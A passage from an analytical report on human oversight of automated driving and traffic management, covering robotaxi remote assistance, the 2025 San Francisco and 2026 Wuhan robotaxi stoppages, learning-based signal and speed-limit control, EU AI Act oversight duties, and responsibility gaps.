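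Waymo's assistance agents wait in a pool until a car sends a request, handle it, and return to the pool. This spares them the long, uneventful monitoring that people do badly. But a car sends a request only when its software registers a problem. If the software fails to detect a cyclist, the car won't send a request, and no agent will learn of the danger in time. Remote assistance therefore does not protect against silent failures, which are the main reason for having a supervising driver at Level 2.

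### One request, from the query to the next movement

Motional's letter gives the example of a car that encounters unusual traffic controls at a passenger pick-up and drop-off point. The software detects that it cannot interpret them, stops the car safely, and sends a request to a centre in Las Vegas with a description of the situation and a proposed plan.

An agent there sees the surroundings through the car's outside cameras and sensors, but cannot see into the cabin or hear the passengers. She can approve the plan or suggest a different one, such as two lane changes in a row to get around the blockage. After she answers, the car's software checks the surroundings again before the car moves. If something is now in the way, the car stays where it is, whatever she advised. If advice can't solve the problem, the car remains stopped and Motional may send someone to the scene.

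Waymo's procedure is similar, but the software keeps working on the problem while it waits for the agent, and usually resolves it before the agent replies. Otherwise the reply takes "a matter of seconds" on average. In a video that Waymo cites, the car waits before following a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. When the road clears, the car backs up to make space, and the agent proposes that it merge back into the lane.

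The agent influences what the car does, but the software ultimately determines whether and how the car does it. In Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' terms, she has little authority, so her responsibility should also be small.

### What an adviser can miss

A picture takes time to reach the agent, and her answer takes time to get back. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres during the 500-millisecond round trip to a centre abroad. That delay would matter a great deal to someone steering the car, but it matters less to an adviser, because the software does the driving and most requests that Motional describes come from cars that are stationary or moving very slowly. The seconds she spends thinking are a bigger problem, because a gap in the traffic may close before she answers.

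*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the seven replies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Nobody has established a comparable figure for remote assistance. Tesla, for which delay matters most, did not provide a figure, although it says its system checks connection quality before accepting commands.

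Remote drivers have crashed cars even at low speed. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin, both with a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. In July 2025 a remote driver took over at the monitor's request, sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026 another remote driver hit a barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. In each case the monitor and the remote driver could both have stopped the car, but neither prevented the crash. Each may have relied on the other to act, but the published details are too thin to tell.

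If the connection fails, the adviser can do nothing. The companies say that their cars then find a safe place to stop on their own. This should work for a single car with a broken modem on a quiet street, but it is harder in a disaster, when many cars lose contact at once and the streets are already full. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, both traffic lights and mobile phone networks failed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

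Cameras also show the adviser only part of a scene, and she joins partway through. A driver who has followed a fire engine for a minute knows why the road ahead is blocked, but an adviser who connects after the car has stopped has to work this out from the pictures, perhaps of a city she has never visited.

In one case the NTSB investigated, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that this casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is justified, particularly for advice about how to interpret a scene. A car can check a suggested path against its sensors and reject one that would hit a cyclist, but it often requests help because it cannot interpret the scene itself, and then it has little basis for rejecting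 a wrong interpretation.

### How many people does a fleet need?

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road. Each sends one request an hour, and an agent needs 30 seconds to deal with it. With $N$ cars, $r$ requests per car per hour and $s$ seconds per request, the average number of busy agents is

$$\frac{N \times r \times s}{3600} = \frac{1000 \times 1 \times 30}{3600} \approx 8.3$$

The company needs more than eight agents, because requests do not arrive at even intervals. A standard queueing model, in which requests arrive at random and vary in length, gives these average waits:

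| Agents on duty | Average wait for an agent |
|---|---|
| 9 | 34 s |
| 10 | 9 s |
| 12 | 1.4 s |
| 15 | 0.1 s |

Twelve agents would be too few for a fleet of 1,000 cars if a power cut made every car send ten requests an hour. Answering them all would take about 83 agents. Twelve can answer 1,440 requests an hour. Since cars stand still until they get an answer, and each moving car produces ten requests an hour, twelve agents could keep only about 144 cars moving. After 15 minutes, the number of moving cars would already have fallen to about 210.

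Few companies would pay 83 people to wait for a rare emergency. Companies can instead design cars that need less help, move staff from quieter cities, or take cars off the road before the queue grows. Zoox says it monitors how busy its staff are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco on a Saturday afternoon. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

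*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the state regulator, reports that 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, for a total of at least 53 hours. In 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to fetch it, which leaves up to 64 cases in which someone had to retrieve the car by hand. An account of a later hearing by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this seems to confuse stoppages with vehicles.

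Waymo's published staffing figures do not explain the backlog. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February, for a fleet of 3,000. If each of the 7,000 crossings had required a 30-second answer, 70 agents could have answered them all in 50 minutes. So the requests must have arrived in a burst, taken much longer than 30 seconds, or reached far fewer than 70 people. Waymo certifies agents for particular kinds of request, which may have limited how many could help.

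Emergency dispatchers who needed the cars moved could not get through either. They called Waymo's hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Mass Transit (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a blocked fire engine at 5:46 p.m. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m.

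The suspension did not clear the streets, because ending new trips does not move a car already stuck at a junction. Most reports of trouble reached the city between 6 and 8 p.m. Some robotaxis were also blocking each other. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, points out that someone may have to free particular cars before others can move, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

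Philip Koopman, an expert on automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right but incomplete, because the cars' need for confirmation was a software choice. Waymo's managers had decided when cars should seek help, how many people would provide it, and when to withdraw the fleet. At the hearing, Waymo apologised and said it had adjusted the software, trained hotline staff and begun to sort problems by urgency.

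### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

More than 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan on a Tuesday evening. Some stood in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes a passenger whose screen promised staff within five minutes. Nobody came, and when he pressed the emergency button, he was told that staff were on their way. He was able to open the door and leave. Others were afraid to step into the traffic, and some reportedly waited almost two hours, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The police reported no injuries.

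The police blamed a "system failure". 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered each car's minimal risk manoeuvre, a stop in place. It also mentions several rear-end collisions. Baidu had not published the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), so the lost-connection explanation remains unconfirmed.

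If the cars could not reach their remote advisers, the remedy differs from San Francisco's, because more advisers would not have helped. The cars would have needed to be able to leave the middle lane on their own. A draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, would require cars to handle such problems with their onboard systems, and not leave them to remote staff, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

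A stop that is safe for one car can also be dangerous when a hundred cars make it at once. Designers of minimal risk manoeuvres usually assume a single fault in ordinary traffic, but when one cause affects the whole fleet, all the cars carry out the manoeuvre together and can close a ring road.

### When pulling over is the wrong thing to do

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to General Motors' Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software then began to pull the car over while she was still underneath, dragging her about 6 metres. Regulators withdrew Cruise's permit, and the company eventually shut its service down, as Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports.

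Clearing the lane after a collision is normally sensible because a stationary car may cause another crash. In this case there was a much stronger reason not to move, and the car failed to respond to it. A human driver who knew she had just hit someone would probably have stayed where she was or got out to look.

Remote staff could talk to people at the scene, call for help and give advice afterwards, but they could not brake the car in time. The car did not need their approval for the manoeuvre, and even an adviser who opened the cameras at once would have had to realise, from pictures of the surroundings, that someone was under the car.

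Other companies face the same difficulty. Waymo says in its letter that an alert about a possible collision should reach a human operator in about 100 milliseconds, but that the car will pull over whether or not the operator confirms the collision. It does not explain how the software rules out a trapped person. A stricter rule would keep the car still after any possible contact with a pedestrian until someone has looked. This would leave some cars in dangerous places for longer, and it would work only if a person responded quickly, which did not happen on 20 December.

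### What the companies disclose

The replies to Markey contain more detail about remote staff than the companies had previously made public:

| Company | Where remote staff work | Training and working conditions | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | 12-hour shifts, three or four days in a row | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
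| Motional | Nevada | About 60 days of training | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | Regular drug tests; fatigue programme | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas, California | About 7.5 hours of active work per shift | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | New certification every six months | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | Several US centres | Training to California's requirements | 333 ms at worst |

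About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences, which Markey's office regards as a safety risk. Waymo says it trains them in local road rules and reserves the most complex emergencies for its American staff. The school-bus case shows that an adviser's knowledge of traffic law can matter, but it is unclear from Markey's report whether the agent involved held an American licence. In 2025 the testing company TÜV SÜD audited the programme at Waymo's request and confirmed that it follows an industry guideline for remote assistance. The audit is useful evidence about Waymo's procedures, but not about how it copes with a surge.

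All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars. Motional disclosed only that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. These percentages do not show whether the total number of remote interactions rose or fell.

Waymo argues that the number of requests is not a meaningful measure, because its cars resolve most of them before an agent answers. This is a fair objection to the raw count, but an outsider would still need to know how many requests agents did answer, and how long cars waited in the road, to work out whether 70 people are enough. The fleet has also grown since then, to more than 4,000 cars in 15 cities according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an American investigation. At the hearing in March, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to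 vehicles.

San Francisco does not know where its 1,593 stoppages happened or how long each one lasted, because Waymo gave the state regulator these details in confidence. The Voice, a local news site, reports that a judge had reprimanded the company for withholding even the total as a trade secret. The city wants the details to plan for emergencies. A competitor might also learn something from them, but the cars stalled on public streets, where other drivers could see them.

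Markey plans a bill that would set standards for remote staff's locations, qualifications and connection delays, and require companies to report on their operations. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants rules to ensure that backup staff are available after a catastrophic failure. Her proposal addresses the San Francisco backlog more directly, since nothing suggests that slow connections or missing licences caused it.

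### If the cars crash less, does control matter?

Driverless cars do not get tired, drunk or distracted, as human drivers do. Waymo reports in its letter that, over their first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers in the same areas. If this is right, human control may add nothing to safety, or even reduce it. A remote agent's error led a car to pass a school bus, and Tesla's remote drivers hit a fence and a barricade. On this view, the safest policy would be to keep people away from the controls.

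The company produced this figure itself. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published an earlier comparison in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covered 56.7 million miles and also found fewer injury crashes than for human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates. Peer review makes the method easier to trust, but the researchers were assessing their own employer. Human benchmarks are also uncertain, because drivers do not report every crash to the police.

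Neither distance is long enough to support firm conclusions about deaths. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year and about 40,000 people die, or 1.2 per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would average about 1.5 deaths in 127 million miles and have about a one in five chance of recording none. This estimate is rough because city streets differ from the national average, but the evidence is clearly stronger for injuries than for deaths.

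If the 90% figure is accurate, it would be a good argument against having a remote supervisor watch each car, ready to brake. Supervisors would face the same vigilance problem as drivers, with a delay added. The theory of meaningful human control does not require such supervision anyway, and avoiding serious injuries is surely one of the reasons a car should track.

But crash rates leave out some of the harm, such as the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late and the passengers stranded on the ring road in Wuhan. They also average over the conditions in which the fleet has run so far. Koopman argues that, after the power cut, regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, and no number of ordinary trips can provide that proof.

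The low crash rate depends on human decisions. Waymo chooses the cities, roads and weather in which its cars operate, and its managers can withdraw them. Public authorities have also begun to control where and when fleets run. San Francisco now uses geofences to keep robotaxis away from large events, according to GSMinfo. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that China suspended new Level 4 licences and stopped companies from expanding their fleets after the Wuhan stoppage. When Baidu's cars returned to Wuhan in August, users could call them only in some outlying districts, away from the busiest streets.

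This kind of control matters more for a fleet than for individual drivers because all the cars run similar software. A driver who misunderstands a closed motorway ramp endangers the people around one car, but a software fault can affect many cars. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes a recall in June after several Waymo cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. Remote advisers could not have corrected that fault one car at a time, since a car that does not recognise a closure will not request help with it. People with authority over the whole fleet had to decide to change the software.

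## How can traffic management be kept under human control?

The ramp closures that some Waymo cars drove past were instructions from the people who run the road. Software now issues many such instructions, including green-light times and motorway speed limits, often without anyone approving each change. Staff still watch the roads from a *traffic management centre*, the road authority's control room, but much of the human influence comes from the goals and limits people set for the software.

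### What the software decides

*Adaptive signals* adjust their green times to the traffic that detectors measure, whereas fixed-time signals repeat a preset plan. *Ramp metering* uses a traffic light on a slip road to let cars join a motorway one or two at a time. *Variable speed limits* change with conditions and appear on electronic signs. Software also recommends routes, and it sends messages to *connected vehicles*, which exchange data with the roadside or with a control centre. Arrangements differ from place to place, but they typically look like this:

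| Function | Who sets the objective | Who can override it | How soon an override works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive signals | City traffic engineers, within the supplier's options | An operator who loads a fixed plan, or police at the junction | Within a signal cycle or two |
| Ramp metering | The motorway authority, weighing motorway flow against queues on the slip road | An operator who switches the meter off | Seconds at the light, longer on the motorway |
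| Variable speed limits | The road authority, within national rules | An operator | Seconds on the sign, then as drivers reach it |
| Route advice | The authority for its signs, a company for its app | An operator for the signs, the company for the app | Minutes, as drivers reach the next turning |
| Messages to connected vehicles | The authority for the message, the manufacturer for the car's response | The authority can withdraw the message | Seconds, if the connection works |

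In the last two rows, the authority controls only part of the process. If an app sends drivers down a residential street to save them two minutes, the city cannot change the app's objective, but it can close the street to through traffic, which affects everyone.

Some automation exists only to prevent dangerous commands. Balfe et al., in *Impact of automation*, describe the interlocking on British railways, which has long stopped signallers from setting conflicting routes for two trains. Traffic signals have a similar safeguard against showing green to conflicting traffic streams, but it does not determine who should wait or for how long.

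### Whose delay counts?

Suppose a signal-controlled pedestrian crossing lies on a road with one lane each way. Each lane carries 600 cars an hour and could carry 1,800 if the light were always green. Once per cycle, the cars face a red light for 20 seconds. Pedestrians may start to cross during the first 10 of these, and the other 10 give them time to finish. The software may choose a cycle length $C$ of between 60 and 120 seconds. If cars and pedestrians arrive at a steady rate, their average waits in seconds are

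$$d_{\text{car}} = \frac{20^2}{2C\,(1 - 600/1800)} = \frac{300}{C} \qquad d_{\text{ped}} = \frac{(C-10)^2}{2C}$$

| Cycle | Average wait per car | Total car delay per hour | Average wait per pedestrian | Longest wait for a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 5.0 s | 100 min | 20.8 s | 50 s |
| 90 s | 3.3 s | 67 min | 35.6 s | 80 s |
| 120 s | 2.5 s | 50 min | 50.4 s | 110 s |

Software that minimises total vehicle delay will set a 120-second cycle. Compared with the shortest cycle, this saves each car 2.5 seconds but makes each pedestrian wait about 30 seconds longer.

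The city could count people instead of vehicles. With 1.5 people in each car and 300 pedestrians an hour, the total delay is 254 minutes at the shortest cycle, 60 seconds, and 327 minutes at the longest, so the software would choose the shortest. But with only 50 pedestrians an hour, the totals are 167 and 117 minutes, and the software would again choose the longest. Since counting people protects pedestrians only where there are many of them, the city could instead protect them everywhere with a rule that nobody should wait more than a minute, which would add a small delay for each driver.

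Each of these objectives is a policy choice, although "minimise delay" sounds technical. Minimising delay can also affect safety. In *Regulating jaywalking behaviour in adaptive traffic signal control*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues model pedestrians' decisions to cross on red as depending partly on how long they have waited.

Much of the research on learning-based signals still measures success by vehicle delay. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports shorter queues and 46% less average vehicle delay than with fixed-time signals at one simulated junction. In a simulation of 12 Toronto junctions, summarised by the US Department of Transportation (US DOT, 2026), the total time spent in the network fell from about 2,303 to 1,878 hours.

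Other researchers do include people outside cars. *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats pedestrians and vehicles together, and another project summarised by US DOT (2026) accounts for pedestrians and cyclists. A city that buys such a system still has to decide how much weight to give each group's time.

### Learning signals on real streets

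Most of these methods use *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries out actions and learns which ones score highest on a formula that people wrote. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) warns that many studies simplify how signals work and test too few levels of traffic. Its own method, also tested in simulation, reduced average delay by 11–32% compared with well-tuned conventional signals, depending on the direction of travel.

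Field evidence is scarcer. In August 2025 the Californian town of San Anselmo began a trial of AI-controlled lights at its busiest junction. According to US DOT's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026), the controller tracks cars, buses, cyclists and pedestrians, runs up to ten traffic simulations a second, and picks the best timing from a set of allowable plans. Engineers have a simple way to keep control, because the software cannot choose a plan they have left out of the set.

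Time spent in traffic fell by about 30%, which saved drivers a combined 91 hours. The summary doesn't include the period this covers or a figure for pedestrians, although the controller tracks them. Town officials were more cautious and told the journalist Ruth Dusseault that the system "may have" reduced vehicle delays by more than 30%. Results from one junction without a comparison site are weak evidence, since traffic could have changed for other reasons.

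In *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues train a language model to control signals, also in a simulator, and describe its reasoning as human-like. Given GPT-4.1's erratic answers about the cyclist, a city would be wise to test such a model's decisions before relying on its explanations.

### A new speed limit every 30 seconds

*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed field trial, in which software has set the speed limits on 17 miles (27 km) of the Interstate 24 motorway near Nashville since March 2024. The software updates the signs on 67 gantries every 30 seconds, so it makes 134 decisions a minute, more than an operator could check.

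People exercise control earlier, through the scoring formula and the limits around it. During training, the software lost points for showing a high speed limit in congestion, and gained points for slowing traffic gradually before a queue and for allowing high speeds when the road was clear. The designers decided how much each of these three parts counted.

They then added rules that the software cannot break:

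- The limit may drop by at most 10 mph from one gantry to the next. If the sign nearest a queue shows 30 mph, the one before it may show no more than 40.
- The limit must stay close to the speed at which traffic is moving.
- It may not exceed the maximum for that stretch, which operators can lower for roadworks.
- It may not rise at a single gantry and then fall again. A driver who would have seen 30, 60 and 50 sees 30, 50 and 50.

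The traffic management centre asked for the second rule, partly so that it could easily explain the limits to drivers. In return, it gave up some possible performance, because the rule excludes some more ambitious ways of smoothing out stop-and-go traffic. The tracking condition requires the software to follow that choice.

The researchers report that the learned policy ran without correction up to 98% of the time, excluding gantries with lower maximum limits. With those gantries included, the figure was 81% westbound and 87% eastbound. Even without them, the rules corrected 13.5% of decisions in the eastbound peak. Software made all these corrections, so they don't show how often operators intervened. A low correction rate may mean that the policy is good or that the rules are loose.

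Speed is a good reason not to wait for an operator's approval. The researchers identified 546 cases of unusual congestion, such as after a crash, and the software responded in less than a minute on average. The centre had records of only 337 of these cases, and staff entered them more than nine minutes after the congestion began. Operators may have noticed some cases before recording them, but a warning that waited for the record would often have come too late.

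Crash rates fell by 26%, and rates of secondary crashes, which follow an earlier crash, fell by 50%. Zhang and colleagues call these results preliminary. The comparison is between the road with and without variable speed limits, so it cannot show that the learned policy is safer than the simpler rules it replaced. The better evidence for the policy is that it correctly warned drivers of slow traffic 88.6% of the time, a 14% improvement on those rules.

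Each new version of the software spends about a month in a test environment with live traffic data before it controls any signs. It then has to pass a checklist of required behaviour. By December 2024 the team had done this for 16 releases. These tests give people time to think about a change, which they don't have in the 30 seconds between updates.

### What is left for the operators?

The trade publication Intertraffic argues that operators are most useful during unusual disruptions, such as an overturned trailer full of pigs, a power failure that knocks out dozens of signals, or a sports event that ends late and releases thousands of people into the city centre. Software may detect the problem and propose a response, but someone has to balance competing priorities and talk to the police and other agencies. This is plausible, but such a division of work leaves operators with only the hardest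 cases, as Bainbridge warned.

There is little evidence on how well they handle these cases. Field trials mainly measure traffic, and there seem to be no good published figures on how often operators in road control rooms override automated advice, or how often they are right to do so.

*Ecological interface design the proximity compatibility principle* (2019) reports a mildly encouraging result from a laboratory experiment on road traffic management. Participants adapted their decisions to how reliable the automation was, even though nobody told them its reliability. But they could learn this only by seeing the automation succeed and fail, and such learning is harder when failures are rare.

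*ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Europe's Rail, 2026) describes a Dutch simulation in which automated trains gave traffic and network controllers more work. The information from the trains did not fit the controllers' existing software and procedures. Europe's Rail also expects more boredom, fatigue and loss of skill as rail jobs shift towards monitoring. Control room staff could therefore have too little to do on most days and too much during an incident.

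A road authority could find out more at little cost by logging every override with the operator's reason and checking what happened to traffic afterwards. It could also run regular drills with the automation switched off, so that operators keep the skills they will need if it fails.

### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a *safety component* in the management and operation of road traffic. A safety component either performs a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed. Software like Nashville's, which warns drivers of queues, would probably qualify. Adaptive signals are harder to classify, because if a separate safeguard still prevents conflicting green lights, a failure of the optimising software may cause only a long queue. Ordinary route advice seems less likely to qualify.

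Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system safely. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

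These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as traffic management.

The Act ties the amount of oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and setting, and does not require a person to approve every output. An authority could therefore run a system that makes 134 decisions a minute, provided its staff can tell when something is wrong and intervene. If they stop the system, blank signs and dark signals would create new dangers, so the software should fall back on a fixed plan that engineers have prepared.

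Article 14 overlaps with the tracing condition but doesn't require operators to understand their own responsibility. A traffic management centre could give an operator a training certificate and a stop button, yet leave her unsure whether anyone would blame her for not pressing it.

### Bringing the road into the theory

Early work on meaningful human control concentrated on people and what they want a vehicle to do. The *Integrated System Proximity* framework of Calvert and colleagues adds the vehicle and the infrastructure to the proximity scale:

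| | Distal | Proximal |
|---|---|---|
| People | Policymakers, designers | Drivers |
| Vehicle | Legislation, operational design domain | Objectives and limits of the driving software |
| Infrastructure | Road design, traffic management centres, messages to vehicles | Traffic signals, road markings, signs |

Only people have reasons of their own, and they build these reasons into vehicles and roads, for example when a council chooses a road layout or an engineer writes the objective for a traffic signal. The tracking condition then applies to every component, and the tracing condition applies to the people who built in those reasons.

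A road authority could use the framework as a checklist. Suppose a council wants cars to drive at 30 km/h past a school when classes start and end. Staff would ask where this reason appears in each row. The electronic sign may show 30 while the digital map that automated cars use still has 50. The school may have changed its hours without telling the traffic management centre. A connected car may receive the right limit and treat it as advice. The authority can name a person responsible for checking each of these links and keeping it correct.

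Calvert and colleagues admit that the position of some components on the scale is debatable, and that the framework is a static picture of a changing system. The more serious limit is that it provides no guidance on what to do when reasons conflict. It would help the council find the outdated map, but not decide whether a bus should get a green light before a group of children.

### Three ways to share a street

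Conflicts are most common where automated cars mix with ordinary drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. They misread each other's intentions, and some people may exploit a cautious car by stepping in front of it because they know it will brake. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, examine three remedies that the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids had discussed:

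| Strategy | Example | Values at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cars imitate human drivers | A car exceeds the speed limit where most drivers do | Safety, democracy, accountability |
| People adapt to the cars | A wearable device buzzes when a pedestrian takes a risk | Autonomy, dignity, freedom, justice, privacy |
| Drivers handle the hard cases | The car hands over control at a busy crossing | Safety, innovation, productivity and leisure |

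Letting automated cars imitate human drivers is a problem for democracy, because a company's engineers would decide which traffic laws no longer apply. Making people adapt to the cars is unfair to pedestrians, who never chose to have them on their street. Handing the hard cases to a human brings back all the difficulties of takeover.

Mecacci and colleagues propose asking instead who should control which part of the system, and when. At a zebra crossing, they rank pedestrians first, then the people in vehicles, the designers and the road authority. The system follows the first group in this order whose reasons are compatible with those of the groups after it. A pedestrian who crosses lawfully gets priority, and a driver who refuses to stop loses control of the car. If someone stands on the crossing just to block traffic, control passes to the person in the car, who may honk or steer carefully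 around him. The car must not hurt him, because the authority's concern for safety still applies.

The scheme avoids giving any one group permanent priority. But to apply it, a car would have to distinguish a prankster from someone who is confused, or who has stopped because a child dropped a toy. Mecacci and colleagues leave the necessary technology to further research and suggest that physical changes to the street could help. A raised crossing slows every car without the need to detect anyone's intentions.

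They also suggest allowing some speeding where it puts few people at risk, to preserve drivers' freedom. This fits badly with their ranking, under which a driver who ignores the authority's speed limit should lose priority. If a higher speed is safe on a road, the authority can raise the limit there.

### Who controls a row of lorries?

In a *platoon*, several lorries follow each other closely to save fuel. The first transmits its speed and braking to the others, whose software reacts almost at once. *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2018) considers gaps of 0.3 seconds, which is less than 7 metres at 80 km/h. A driver in one of the following lorries sees little except the back of the lorry ahead, and could not brake in time if the software failed.

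In a hypothetical case, a platoon is on its way to Rotterdam's port. The leading driver dislikes the signposted exit and decides to take the next one without telling anybody. Some of the other drivers notice, take the wheel and leave at the correct exit. The rest follow the leader and get stuck in a small town. Their boss fires everyone who arrives late, reasoning that any of them could have turned the wheel.

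Calvert and colleagues disagree with the boss. The following lorries responded to their drivers' proximal reasons, since they turned when someone steered, but not to the distal reason of reaching the port. Even the drivers who left in time were only lucky, because their lorries would have carried them past the exit if they had looked away. The leader knew how the platoon worked and that the others would follow him, so he had meaningful control and bears more of the responsibility.

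The remedy is more automation, so that each lorry would follow the leader only while the leader's route fits its own driver's destination, and would leave the platoon by itself when it no longer does. The leader would also get information about the other drivers and their lorries, and following drivers would get a warning well before they have to drive. The paper argues that following drivers should not be responsible for how their lorries move in the platoon, since they cannot react in time.

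This thought experiment is about a route, where a mistake wastes an hour, so it gives less guidance for emergencies, when there is no time to compare plans. A road authority would also have its own reasons to intervene, since a long row of lorries can block a slip road. It could ban platoons near busy junctions. It could also send them a message to widen the gaps between lorries, but only if the manufacturers had built the lorries to obey it.

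### What metros have that streets lack

Driverless trains have carried passengers since the 1980s. Calvert and colleagues count 64 fully automated metros in 42 cities in 2018, with 1,026 km of line. Copenhagen's metro has run without drivers since 2002 and around the clock since 2009. Calvert and colleagues know of no major accident, injury or death on an automated metro caused primarily by a failure of the automation, but they add that systematic data on minor mishaps are limited.

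Metro operators achieved this mostly by making the task easier. Barriers keep people and other traffic off the track, and many platforms have a second set of doors that open only when a train is in place. Staff in a central control room watch the operation continuously. They monitor a known number of trains on fixed routes, so they have far fewer possibilities to consider than someone watching a city junction through a robotaxi's cameras.

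Passengers still seem to want staff on board automated trains. In a survey of 519 Europeans, Europe's Rail found strong acceptance of automated trains with staff and much lower acceptance of those without. Respondents worried about safety, reliability, cyberattacks and the absence of staff.

Road authorities can copy the control room, but they can copy the segregated track only in some places, such as motorways, bus lanes and separate lanes for slow shuttles. People need to cross, park, unload and cycle on ordinary streets, and a barrier between them and automated cars would also block access to their homes.

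## Who is responsible when an automated vehicle causes harm?

Automated cars on ordinary streets will eventually hit somebody. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* assumes that such cars will crash less often than average drivers do, and asks who should answer for the remaining crashes. A driver, several engineers, a manager and a road authority may each have contributed to a crash, but each may have known or controlled too little to deserve the blame.

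### Four kinds of gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that fair blame requires knowledge and control, and that nobody can fully predict a machine that learns from experience. Society would therefore have to give up such machines or accept that no one is to blame for what they do. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) reply that this is only one of four gaps, and that learning machines are only one of the causes.

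The gap Matthias described concerns *culpability*, or deserving blame for wrongdoing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a car that combines one company's automation with a second company's software and a third company's machine learning, trained partly on data from other drivers. One agency sets the standards, another regulates traffic and a third licenses the driver. The car causes an avoidable crash, but everyone involved has a good excuse because no one could have foreseen or prevented it alone.

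*Moral accountability* is the everyday duty to explain one's actions to others. Suppose a car brakes hard on a clear motorway and a motorcyclist runs into the back of it. He asks the driver why she stopped. She doesn't know, and if the software learned its behaviour from data, its engineers may not know either. The lack of an explanation matters even if nobody did anything wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that such questions build trust, and that people take more care when they expect to have to explain themselves.

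*Public accountability* is the duty of officials to justify their actions to a forum that can question and judge them, such as a council or a court. If residents ask why pedestrians at a junction wait so long, the traffic department may have to refer them to a supplier that treats its software as a trade secret. The decision about waiting times has moved from officials to programmers and data analysts, whom the public cannot easily question.

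*Active responsibility* is the duty to prevent harm. People can fail at it because they don't recognise the duty, like a manager who believes that drivers' misuse of her product is not her responsibility. They can also recognise the duty but be unable to fulfil it, like a Level 2 driver who knows she must watch the road but cannot stay attentive for an hour.

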